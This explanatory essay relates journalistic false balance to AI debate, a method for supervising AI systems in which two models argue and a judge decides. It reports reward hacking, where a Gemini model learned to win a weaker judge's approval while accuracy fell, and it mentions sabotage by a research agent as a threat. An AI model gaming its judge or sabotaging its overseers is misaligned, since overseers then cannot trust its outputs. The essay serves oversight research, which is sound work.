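# False balance and the judges of AI debates

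## False balance in the news and debate between AI systems

False balance is presenting two positions as more equally supported than the evidence warrants. The term comes from criticism of the news media, and the standard example is an article that gives equal space to a climate scientist and a climate sceptic on a question that researchers regard as settled. The false-balance effect occurs when readers then give the weaker position more credence than it deserves. AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Debate also gives both positions equal space, and in many experiments one of them is false by design.

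### Balance as a journalistic norm

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) takes its account of journalistic balance from the media scholar Robert Entman. Under this norm, reporters present the views of legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides and give each side roughly equal attention. The norm began as a safeguard, since it keeps a reporter's own sympathies in check in a political dispute. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom the paper also cites, argued that the same rule causes trouble in science because equal space suggests equal scientific weight. Reporters follow the rule partly because most have neither the time nor the training to find out which of two experts is right. Quoting both becomes, in a phrase of the communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters, "a surrogate for validity checks". This leaves the reader, who usually knows less than the reporter, to weigh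 the claims.

The British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how this can go wrong. Grimes (2019) recounts in *A dangerous balancing act* that the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that the vaccine might cause autism. His evidence was very weak (it later turned out to be fraudulent), and specialist reporters mostly ignored it. Campaigners took the story to non-specialists instead. By 2000, one in ten British science stories was about MMR, and non-specialists wrote more than 80% of those. Vaccination rates fell and measles came back. Grimes blames the two-sided coverage for much of this, though we can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of the amount of coverage from the sequence of events alone.

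Boykoff and Boykoff made the problem widely known by measuring it in newspaper coverage of global warming. They randomly sampled 636 stories published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming. They relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for the state of the science. Of the 340 stories, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the idea that natural fluctuations alone explain the warming. Another 35.29% gave both views but stressed the human contribution, which most closely matched the science. The rest were split almost evenly between stories that stressed doubt about the human contribution and stories that left the doubters out.

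People often overstate this result. Grimes, for example, writes that almost all articles in the leading American papers gave the two sides equal coverage, but the figure was just over half. Coverage of the causes of warming did not differ significantly from the scientific view in 1988 and 1989, and began to diverge from it in 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff report a higher share of balanced stories, 78.20%, on what governments should do about warming. But that is partly a political question, on which balance is easier to justify, so the figure for causes is clearer evidence of false balance.

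Later content studies have disagreed about how common false balance still is, but McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) found little of it in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They examined 2,662 relevant pieces published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and found only 150 that were falsely balanced and 2,397 that were accurate.

Counts of this kind cannot measure what readers conclude from the articles. That requires experiments, and in some of them balanced reports have made a weak position look stronger than it is.

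### Why AI developers want debates

Developers shape the behaviour of AI models largely through feedback. A person, or another model standing in for a person, rates what the model produces, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains why this gets harder as the tasks do. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise success at others they cannot perform themselves, such as a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice, so developers learn very little from that person's approval. The paper proposes having a second AI system point out the flaws. Since its criticisms may also be flawed, the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

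Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow both points even if they had thought of neither. If the two systems are strong debaters, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so a judge can learn from a short exchange about the far larger set of arguments that nobody has time to read. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who could never find the best move can still count the score at the end of a game between experts.

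Debate is meant to prevent what researchers call judge hacking, in which a model wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. This has already happened in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. The reward kept rising during training, but the share of correct answers fell because the model was learning what the judge would accept. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that attacked each solution before the judge ruled, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

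### One debate, step by step

The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) shows the procedure clearly. The judges were always people. Most of the debaters were also people, many of them from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. In some sessions, the language model GPT-4 took their place.

1. The judge reads a question about a science fiction story that she has not seen, with one correct and one incorrect answer. She states her credence in each answer, meaning the probability she gives it. With nothing to go on, judges nearly always started close to 50%.
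2. Chance assigns one answer to each debater. Both debaters have the full story in front of them, so one of them has to defend an answer that the story does not support.
3. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that the judge and the two debaters take turns. A debater's speech may run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation from the story. The software highlights these quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine.
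4. On each of her turns the judge can put questions to the debaters. She also updates her credences, say to 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, and chooses between another round and a final verdict.
5. Everyone receives a score. The judge's is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is her final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she prolonged the debate. Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final credence in the answer that debater defended.

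The judge's score is logarithmic. Leaving aside the small penalty for length, a judge who finishes at 70% on the correct answer scores about −0.51, one who stays at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct, and one who finishes at 30% scores about −1.74. Under this rule, a judge gets the best average score by reporting what she really believes. If the arguments have persuaded her and she moves back towards 50% to seem fair, she should expect a lower score.

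When developers use debate for training, they turn the judge's verdict into a reward. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge model for eight separate votes on each exchange. If six went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always sum to 1, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Their critic had no answer of its own to defend and responded to whatever the solver wrote. Most experiments on judges still assign each debater an answer to defend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known developments in science and technology. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

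To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. This consultant argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one system that may or may not be honest tries to win a person's approval.

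The comparison may make debate look better than it is. A real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thinks correct, and a capable one would be right far more than half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes this objection and treats open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, as the cleaner baseline. This baseline is harder for debate to beat, because a judge may do quite well just by believing the adviser.

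### What debate assumes about its judges

The central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Otherwise, the same training teaches them to lie well.

Their theoretical support for the claim comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve different kinds of problem. They prove that for any problem in a very large class (PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes), a fast judge can be designed so that perfectly played debates always give the right answer. For example, suppose one debater, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. She must also say how many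 lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half, and at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and they repeat the process on that half until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about *n* halvings.

The argument assumes that the judge is an algorithm chosen by the theorist and that the dispute ends in a fact the algorithm can check without error. Disputes over what a body of evidence supports rarely end that way. Irving and colleagues note that debates can be short because refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, but this rule is tricky to apply when a strong case consists of many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater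 has overstated it. They also concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Climate change and vaccine safety, on which newspapers published falsely balanced coverage, are questions that depend on this kind of cumulative evidence.

The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises similar doubts about whether the central claim holds outside subjects where facts are easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

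Irving and Askell (2019) proposed a programme of research into these doubts in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question about human psychology, which progress in machine learning will not answer. They describe debate as an amplifier. An honest debater helps a biased judge who is willing to adjust by exposing the bias, but a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it, and training will then produce more confirmation. They suggest that debate might work if judges are above some threshold of ability and fail otherwise, but they call this only an intuition and say that, if the threshold exists, nobody knows whether people are above it.

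"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge, since the AI systems of the time could not hold a debate in ordinary language. The experimenters would need to know the true answer, and the false one would have to be plausible. The debaters would have to know more than the judge, who would still need to be able to check some facts. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout took the liar for the honest debater. This happened because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In the next trial, a judge could ask questions.

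The issue is still open, and safety arguments now depend on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage the company that runs it. One of its key claims is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. Their summary post of the same title lists "good human input" among the conditions.

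### From the reader to the judge

False balance suggests one way that input could be bad. A judge who reads two equally long, fluent and confident cases might give the weaker one more credit than its arguments deserve. Research on news audiences is a reason to check whether judges of AI debates make this mistake, but debates differ from balanced articles in two ways that could change the answer.

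The first difference is that debaters answer each other. A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* article quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff reports that some scientists believe humanity is overheating the planet, then that sceptics see no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Neither side responds to the other, so the reader can't tell which would come off worse if they did. In a debate, the judge can see a quotation from the source refute a claim. But a dishonest debater can offer rebuttals too, and a confident reply to a sound point may give the impression of a controversy where there is none.

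The other difference is that experimenters assign the sides regardless of which answer is true. (In the original proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may even choose the same one; Irving and colleagues fixed the sides in their experiments to test whether honesty wins.) When a newspaper quotes a dissenting expert, the reader can reasonably take the dissent as a sign that experts are divided. In a debate with assigned sides, there would be opposition however lopsided the evidence, so a judge who understands the set-up should infer nothing from its existence, though she always faces a capable advocate for the false answer. If she has no prior knowledge of the subject, she should start at even odds, unlike someone reading about a settled scientific question. A false-balance effect would therefore have to show in how far she moves from even odds after reading the arguments.

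## What over-crediting the weaker side means, and how it would show

A judge over-credits the weaker side when she gives it a higher credence than the arguments warrant. Measuring this mistake requires a standard for what the arguments warrant, which Bayes' rule provides.

### How far a judge ought to move

For a choice between two answers, A and B, Bayes' rule has a convenient form:

odds on A after the debate = odds on A before the debate × likelihood ratio

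The odds on A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this debate if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. If a judge starts at even odds and hears a debate that was nine times as probable if A is true as if B is true, her odds on A become 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.90 in A.

When experimenters assign the sides, someone argues for B whether or not B is right, so the mere fact that someone did has a likelihood ratio of 1. For a newspaper reader, the ratio depends on how easily reporters can find dissenters. If they can find a qualified one on 90% of the questions that divide experts, but on only 30% of the questions experts consider settled, a quotation from a dissenter is three times as likely when experts are divided. If reporters could find a dissenter every time, the ratio would fall to 1, as in the debate.

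So only the content of a debate should move the judge, such as a quotation that settles the point or a question that one debater keeps dodging. The likelihood ratio covers the whole exchange, including what the debaters failed to produce. If a capable debater who has the full text can offer nothing better for B than a strained reading of one line, that is evidence against B, even though the line alone slightly favours B. A judge who credits each debater for every point made and then compares the totals will miss this and rate B too highly.

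Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a real debate, but experimenters know which answers are correct. Over many debates, they can check whether judges are right as often as their credences imply.

### Hidden evidence and unused evidence

A judge may end up too close to 0.50 because the debate format hid evidence from her. For example, a length limit can give a hundred studies on one side the same number of words as a single bad study on the other. If the transcript supports a credence of only 0.60, she is right to say 0.60, even if someone who had read all the evidence would say 0.90. But she may also say 0.60 when the transcript supports 0.90. Someone who knows the full evidence would see the same false balance in both cases, but the judge has made a mistake only in the second.

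The remedies also differ. Longer speeches, or a statement of where most of the evidence lies, might help a judge who lacks information but would do less for one who has the information and underuses it.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, can show whether the format hid evidence from the judges or the judges saw strong evidence and understated their confidence. Across all the debates in which judges gave their favoured answer 0.60, about 60% of those answers will be right if the format hid the evidence, and nearer 90% if the judges understated their confidence. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes calibration from resolution, which is the ability to tell events that occur from events that don't. Hiding evidence lowers resolution but can leave calibration intact. A judge who understates her confidence is poorly calibrated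 but may have excellent resolution. An experimenter can correct her answers afterwards by moving them further from 50%, but this adjustment can't recover evidence that a judge never saw.

### Compression, with a worked example

Compression is movement of a judge's credence towards 50% beyond what the content of the arguments warrants. A simple way to write it is

*c*′ = ½ + *k*(*c* − ½), with 0 < *k* < 1

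where *c* is the warranted credence, *c*′ is the credence the judge reports, and *k* is the fraction of the distance from 50% that she keeps. If the arguments warrant 0.90 and *k* is 0.25, she reports 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.60. These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are an invented illustration and come from no experiment. They describe severe compression: a judge with this *k* can never go above 0.625 or below 0.375, whatever she reads. In terms of odds, she has treated evidence of 9 to 1 as if it were 3 to 2.

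Over-crediting the weaker side raises a judge's expected Brier score, the average squared error of its stated probabilities. If 0.90 is the warranted credence that A is right, A will be right in nine out of ten such debates.

| Credence reported in A | Squared error when A is right | Squared error when A is wrong | Average over ten debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
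| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Compression doubles the average error, although it softens the blow in the one debate where A is wrong. The extra cost is always (*c* − *c*′)², which here is 0.3², or 0.09. Yet the judge picks A every time whether she reports 0.90 or 0.60, and so she is right in 90% of debates in both cases. An experiment that records only right and wrong verdicts can't detect the difference. (A developer who needs only the verdict may not care about it either.)

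Averages across judges can also mislead by hiding differences between them. A mean credence of 0.60 could come from a group in which everyone said 0.60, or from one in which a quarter of the judges followed the argument to 0.90 and the rest gave up and said 0.50. If those who gave up then guess, the second group is right only 60% of the time. Researchers need the individual credences to tell these cases apart.

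If a developer uses the judge's credence as a reward, compression shrinks the honest debater's advantage. It lowers the reward for the debater defending A from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises her opponent's from 0.10 to 0.40, so the margin falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Arguing for the better-supported answer still earns a higher reward, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. If the reward is otherwise just as noisy, a margin a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as many debates to give an equally clear signal. Some training methods rescale rewards, which would undo much of the damage when every debate is compressed equally.

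The greater danger is that the verdict of a judge near 50% is easy to change. Suppose the confident manner of the debater defending B moves the judge 15 points towards B. If she starts at 0.90 for A, she ends at 0.75 and still picks A. If she starts at 0.60, she ends at 0.45 and picks B, so the training rewards the wrong debater. From 0.60, a shift of 10 points would have produced a tie.

This calculation assumes that the push is added after the compression. If the judge compresses everything, including the effect of the confident manner, she goes from 0.75 to about 0.56 and A still wins. Compression therefore affects verdicts most when it combines with an influence it does not weaken, such as a habit of siding with whoever spoke last.

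### What to look for in a judge's answers

Judges in most debate experiments start close to 50%, so compression would appear only as judges not moving far enough from there. Compression is easier to see when judges already have an opinion, or when they state their credence after hearing one side and again after hearing the other.

In that situation, compression pulls credences towards 0.50 whether the answer a judge favours is right or wrong. For example, a credence of 0.80 in the correct answer might fall to 0.65, while one of 0.20 rises to 0.35. If equal numbers of judges start at each level, the average stays at 0.50 and the debate seems to have had no effect, even though the judges who began right are now less confident in the correct answer. If those judges make up 80% of the total, the average falls from 0.68 to 0.59.

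Even this pattern doesn't prove a mistake, because people are often overconfident and reasons against their answer help correct that. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer and then list a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only listing contradicting reasons made their confidence more appropriate. An opponent in a debate supplies such reasons, so some loss of confidence may be what a developer wants.

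Whether a fall in confidence is a mistake therefore depends on calibration. In the example, 80% of the judges started with the right answer and each was 80% sure of the answer she favoured, so they were well calibrated, and falling to 65% made them underconfident. If only 65% had started with the right answer, the same fall would have corrected their overconfidence. Compression is the better diagnosis when credences move towards 50% from both directions and this makes calibration worse.

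Several other things can happen to a judge that look similar:

- **Plain persuasion.** The debater with the weaker case may simply be better at arguing. Persuasion moves the judge towards a particular answer and can take her past 50%, which compression alone cannot do. Experimenters can test for it by making the debaters swap sides. The effect of a persuasive debater will follow that debater to the other answer, whereas compression hurts whichever answer has the better support.
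- **Justified uncertainty.** The evidence available may really support only 60%. In that case about 60% of the answers to which judges give that credence will be right, and there is nothing to correct.
- **Arguments too tangled to judge.** A debater may build a case so intricate that the judge can't find the flaw in it. She stays near 50% because she can't tell who is right, and saying so is accurate. Stretching her credences would not help, because they no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. More time or a more expert judge might.

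People also pull probabilities toward 50:50 outside debates. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) reports experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Some had to work out a probability from a starting chance and a piece of evidence, then say how sure they were that the correct figure lay within a narrow band around their answer. They expressed some doubt about more than 90% of these answers, and the more doubt they expressed, the closer their answers were to 50:50. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for instance by giving the numbers as algebraic expressions, participants expressed more doubt and their answers moved closer to 50:50.

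Judges of difficult questions would therefore probably pull their credences toward the middle with a single adviser as well. An experiment can show that the two-sided format is responsible only if judges do this more with two sides than without them, on the same evidence.

### Why a judge might do it

The judge may see two speakers and infer that opinion is split. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, describes a November 2009 BBC debate between Fred Singer, a prominent climate sceptic, and Robert Watson, a scientific adviser to the British government. Both had distinguished careers and spoke calmly. Shapiro couldn't see how a lay viewer would learn from the debate that Watson spoke for the scientific consensus and Singer for a small minority. He thought Singer had arguably come off better.

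The psychologist Derek Koehler has tested whether readers still infer that experts are split when they can see a count of the experts' opinions. In an AI debate, this inference should explain much less of the over-crediting once the judge understands that the sides were assigned regardless of the truth. Researchers could check by telling half the judges how the sides were assigned and leaving the others to assume that each debater believes what it argues.

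Another candidate is people's tendency to spread probability evenly over the options in front of them. Someone who wonders whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week might think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 1/2, or think of seven, one for each day, and start from 1/7. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's estimates leaned towards equal probabilities for all the listed events. Fox and Clemen suspect that people begin with this even split, which they call an ignorance prior, and then adjust it too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. In the working paper that preceded their article, Enke and Graeber (2019) proposed that unsure people compress their estimates towards this same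 starting point.

The effect seems to be real but smaller than it first looked. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication, with 603 participants, of a study of ignorance priors by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. The replication supported the original finding in most scenarios. However, of the eleven effects it estimated, seven were in the same direction but smaller than in the original study, and two could not be distinguished from zero.

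For a judge who knows nothing about the question, the whole mistake would be in the adjustment. An easy way to test this explanation is to hold a debate between three answers, where compression should pull credences towards one third instead of one half.

A judge might also give both debaters equal weight out of a sense that everyone deserves an equal say. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who made joint decisions about what they had seen. The partners gave their two opinions nearly equal weight even when one partner was clearly better at the task.

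Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that 98 men did the task in pairs, 256 times per pair. A faint target appeared in one of two intervals, and each man said which interval he thought it was and how sure he was. When they disagreed, one of them was picked at random to make the final decision. The better partner was right about 70% of the time, yet he went with the weaker partner's choice more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner deferred to the better one only about half the time. Neither showing them their scores nor paying them for correct decisions stopped this.

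Equal weighting is a plausible cause of false balance in committees but a less plausible one in AI debate. The men were weighing their own opinion against a partner's, and they may have wanted to share the blame for mistakes or avoid shutting the partner out. A judge choosing between two AI systems has less reason to do either. The two debaters are also often copies of the same model, equally competent but assigned different answers to defend, so a judge can trust them equally and still find one case better.

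Tversky's report also summarises work with Dale Griffin, published in 1992, on how people weigh evidence. People focus on the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) and too little on its weight (how much it should count). A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer is not credible. According to Griffin and Tversky, people are overconfident when evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot of weight.

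A coin example makes the distinction exact. Suppose a coin is biased 60 to 40 and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds on a heads bias by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen both give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a credence of 77%, although the run of three looks much more convincing.

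In a debate, this could help a false answer that rests on one startling finding against a true one that rests on many modest studies. Skilful writing can make a finding sound more dramatic without making the sample any larger. But attention to strength doesn't by itself always compress the judge's estimate towards 50%. If all the dramatic evidence is on one side, it will push the judge towards that side, perhaps past 50%. It would produce compression mainly when two well-written cases sound about equally impressive but only one has much evidence behind it.

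The closest match to a lopsided debate may come from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). Augenblick and colleagues argue that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they guess something in the middle, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. In one experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks with different proportions of spades and diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. When the decks were nearly identical, people treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they underestimated how informative it was. The same pattern appeared among 500 basketball fans who predicted the results of games, and in betting and financial markets.

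This could produce the compression in the worked example. Suppose that the case for A has a likelihood ratio of 18 and the case for B a ratio of 2 in the other direction, so the correct odds are 9 to 1. A judge who treats the strong case as worth only 6 and the weak one as worth 4 arrives at odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 0.60. But if this explanation is right, judges will not always compress. When one side's argument is weak and the other side has nothing to offer, they will move too far from 50% because they over-credit the weak argument. An experiment that mixes close questions with lopsided ones might therefore find no compression on average, even if judges compress a good deal on some of the questions.

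### When rival advocates inform a judge

Economists have asked a related question about lobbyists, litigants and salespeople, who all know more than the person they are trying to influence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the information was verifiable, so a party could withhold a fact but not invent one.

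On this assumption, a shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need competition. She can assume the worst about anything an adviser leaves out, so the adviser gains nothing by leaving it out. For a decision maker who is less shrewd or less informed, competition is generally not enough. But it can make up for what she lacks when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that one wants to hide is then one that the other wants to reveal.

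This result is encouraging for AI debate, because debaters whose rewards sum to a constant are as opposed as two parties can be. But it depends on the facts being verifiable. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story, but not that it means what a debater claims. The result also concerns only hidden evidence, so it doesn't protect against a judge who has all the facts and gives them the wrong weight. Even on the narrower question of what gets revealed, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on what signals each party can send.

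Shapiro's model is more pessimistic, and he built it with balanced climate coverage in mind. In 1998 a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to recruit and train five independent scientists for media work. One of the plan's measures of success was the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. Shapiro asked what a sensible voter could learn from the news if groups on both sides behaved like this.

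In his model, the experts on a question are either unanimous and correct or evenly divided. A journalist asks one expert at random, who is right with probability γ, and then invites the opposing interest group to reply. She reports both opinions if the group has hired its own expert, and only the first otherwise. Hiring is more expensive when the profession is united against the group, because the hired expert loses standing among colleagues. The voter then chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared difference between that number and the truth, as in the Brier score.

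When groups can afford to hire an advocate only if experts really disagree, the newspaper carries two opinions when the profession is divided and one when it agrees, so the voter can tell which is the case. Shapiro thinks most scientific news is like this. With γ at 0.9, the voter's average loss is 0.05, compared with 0.09 if she heard only one random expert.

If the stakes are high, groups will pay for an advocate even against a consensus. Both sides then always have one, every report contains two opinions, and the voter learns nothing. Her loss is 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to every question. For this to happen, hiring against a consensus must cost less than ½, which is what a group gains by moving the voter from certainty that it is wrong to 50%. Hiring when experts are divided must also cost less than γ − ½ for each time the group needs its advocate.

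γ has a surprising effect in the second condition. The better a science is at settling questions, the more convincing an unopposed report becomes, and the more an interest group gains by making sure such a report is always opposed. So balanced reporting is most likely to fail on the subjects where experts are most likely to agree. The failure also requires competing interest groups. With only one group, the model always allows an outcome in which the voter learns something.

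Shapiro's voter reasons perfectly, with no psychological bias. She stays at 50% because that is all a two-sided report can justify. This is a pure case of the hidden-evidence failure, so low confidence after a balanced report is not enough to show that readers have compressed anything. Shapiro finds some support for the model in the fact that Americans who follow the news more closely know more about politics and science but are no more likely to believe in climate change. However, this is only a correlation, and we would also expect it if readers saw good evidence and underused it.

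A debate with assigned sides reproduces the worst case in the model, since both positions always have an advocate. But the judge can examine the arguments, which Shapiro's voter never can. If she can't follow them, she should stay at 50%, and she would have done better to believe a single adviser who is right 90% of the time. If she can follow them, she may learn more from two opponents than either would have told her alone. How reliable a single adviser must be to serve her better than a debate therefore depends on how well she judges.

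Shapiro also shows that an openly partisan journalist can inform the voter better than a balanced one. She invites the other side to reply only when the first expert has disagreed with her, so the voter can infer that expert's view from whether there is a reply. Something similar could happen in Irving and colleagues' original version of debate, where the systems choose their own answers. If both chose the same answer, their agreement could be evidence for it. Assigning the sides removes that source of information.

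## Experiments on balanced science reporting

A reader of a two-sided report may be right to stay near 50%, because the report may not show where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ruled out this explanation by giving every reader a full count of the experts' opinions. Readers who also saw one comment from each side were worse at telling a lopsided panel from a divided one than readers who did not.

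Most other experiments in this field compare people who read a balanced article with people who read something else. They may measure perceived consensus (how far readers think the experts agree), readers' own beliefs, or what readers intend to do. These can change independently. For example, a reader might conclude that climate scientists are divided and still be sure that people are warming the planet.

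### Readers who had the full count

Koehler's economics experiment used a monthly University of Chicago poll of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants, recruited online, saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Large majorities of the economists agreed with two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

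About half the participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side. On the carbon tax, the supporter wrote, "This is as clear as economics gets", while the opponent thought that a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide. Labels showed which expert agreed with the statement and which disagreed.

Participants then rated the experts' agreement on a seven-point scale. They also estimated the chance that two panel members picked at random would share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages on the screen nearly determine the answers to the last two questions. The chance that two panel members share an opinion is about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage.

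The comments lowered perceived agreement on the lopsided issues and hardly changed it on the divided ones. The effect was small, explaining 2.8% of the variation left over by the experiment's other factors on the three measures combined. It was clear on the seven-point scale, weaker on the question about two economists, and not statistically significant on the question about 20 economists. So the comments distorted readers' answers most when they gave a rough impression and least when they could take the answer almost directly from the percentages. A debate judge has no percentages, so her credence may be closer to a rough impression.

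This experiment matters more for AI debate than the others because Koehler's readers gave too little weight to the balance of expert opinion even though they could see it. In the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), he suggests that people may struggle to discount a plausible argument even when they know that very few experts accept it. A good argument against carbon taxes could reasonably change a reader's mind about the taxes, but it could not change how many economists had supported one, so readers were mistaken to give lower ratings of expert agreement.

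Koehler's readers also knew that they would see a comment from each side however the panel had split. A judge who knows that the debaters' answers were assigned at random is in much the same position, and Koehler's result suggests that this knowledge may help the judge less than it should. The parallel is only partial, because his readers underused a row of percentages beside two comments, whereas a judge has to weigh one argument against another.

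Koehler also found that readers rated the experts' agreement as a better basis for government policy when the supporter's comment came first, at 3.25 on a five-point scale compared with 2.87. The order of the comments affected no other measure, so this may be a fluke. If the effect is real, a similar effect could tip a judge whose credence is already close to 50%.

He had already run three similar experiments on film reviews, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. They then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on the review website Metacritic. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were divided over the others. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews.

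This group distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film than the group that saw only the counts, by 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and differences of 0.2 to 0.5 usually count as small to medium.) In the third experiment, participants had to rate each excerpt before they rated the film, so they could not skip the excerpts. Debate judges also have to read the arguments closely. Koehler thought that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more than written comments do.

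But these figures are weaker evidence about compression than they seem, because Koehler standardised each participant's ratings to allow for the different ways people use a scale, which removes any uniform pull towards the middle. A participant who moved every rating halfway to 50 would have got the same result. Koehler's measure instead detects inconsistency, such as rating one mediocre film far too high because of a glowing excerpt.

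The raw averages are a better guide to compression. The gap between good and mediocre films shrank from 35.4 points to 34.3 in the first experiment, from 33.2 to 32.8 in the second, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third. Even in the third experiment, where the gap shrank most, readers kept about 87% of it, while the judge in the earlier worked example kept only 25% of her distance from the midpoint.

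Some of the effect may also come from reading any excerpts at all. In the second and third experiments, another group read two moderate excerpts instead of the extreme ones. Its scores fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

### Vaccines and climate change

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 participants to read a news article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims against it, one with only claims for it, or an article on something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

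Dixon and Clarke's analysis suggests that the article made readers less certain by making the experts seem divided. That may well be right, but they randomised only the article. Readers who lost confidence for some other reason might then have supposed that the experts lacked confidence too.

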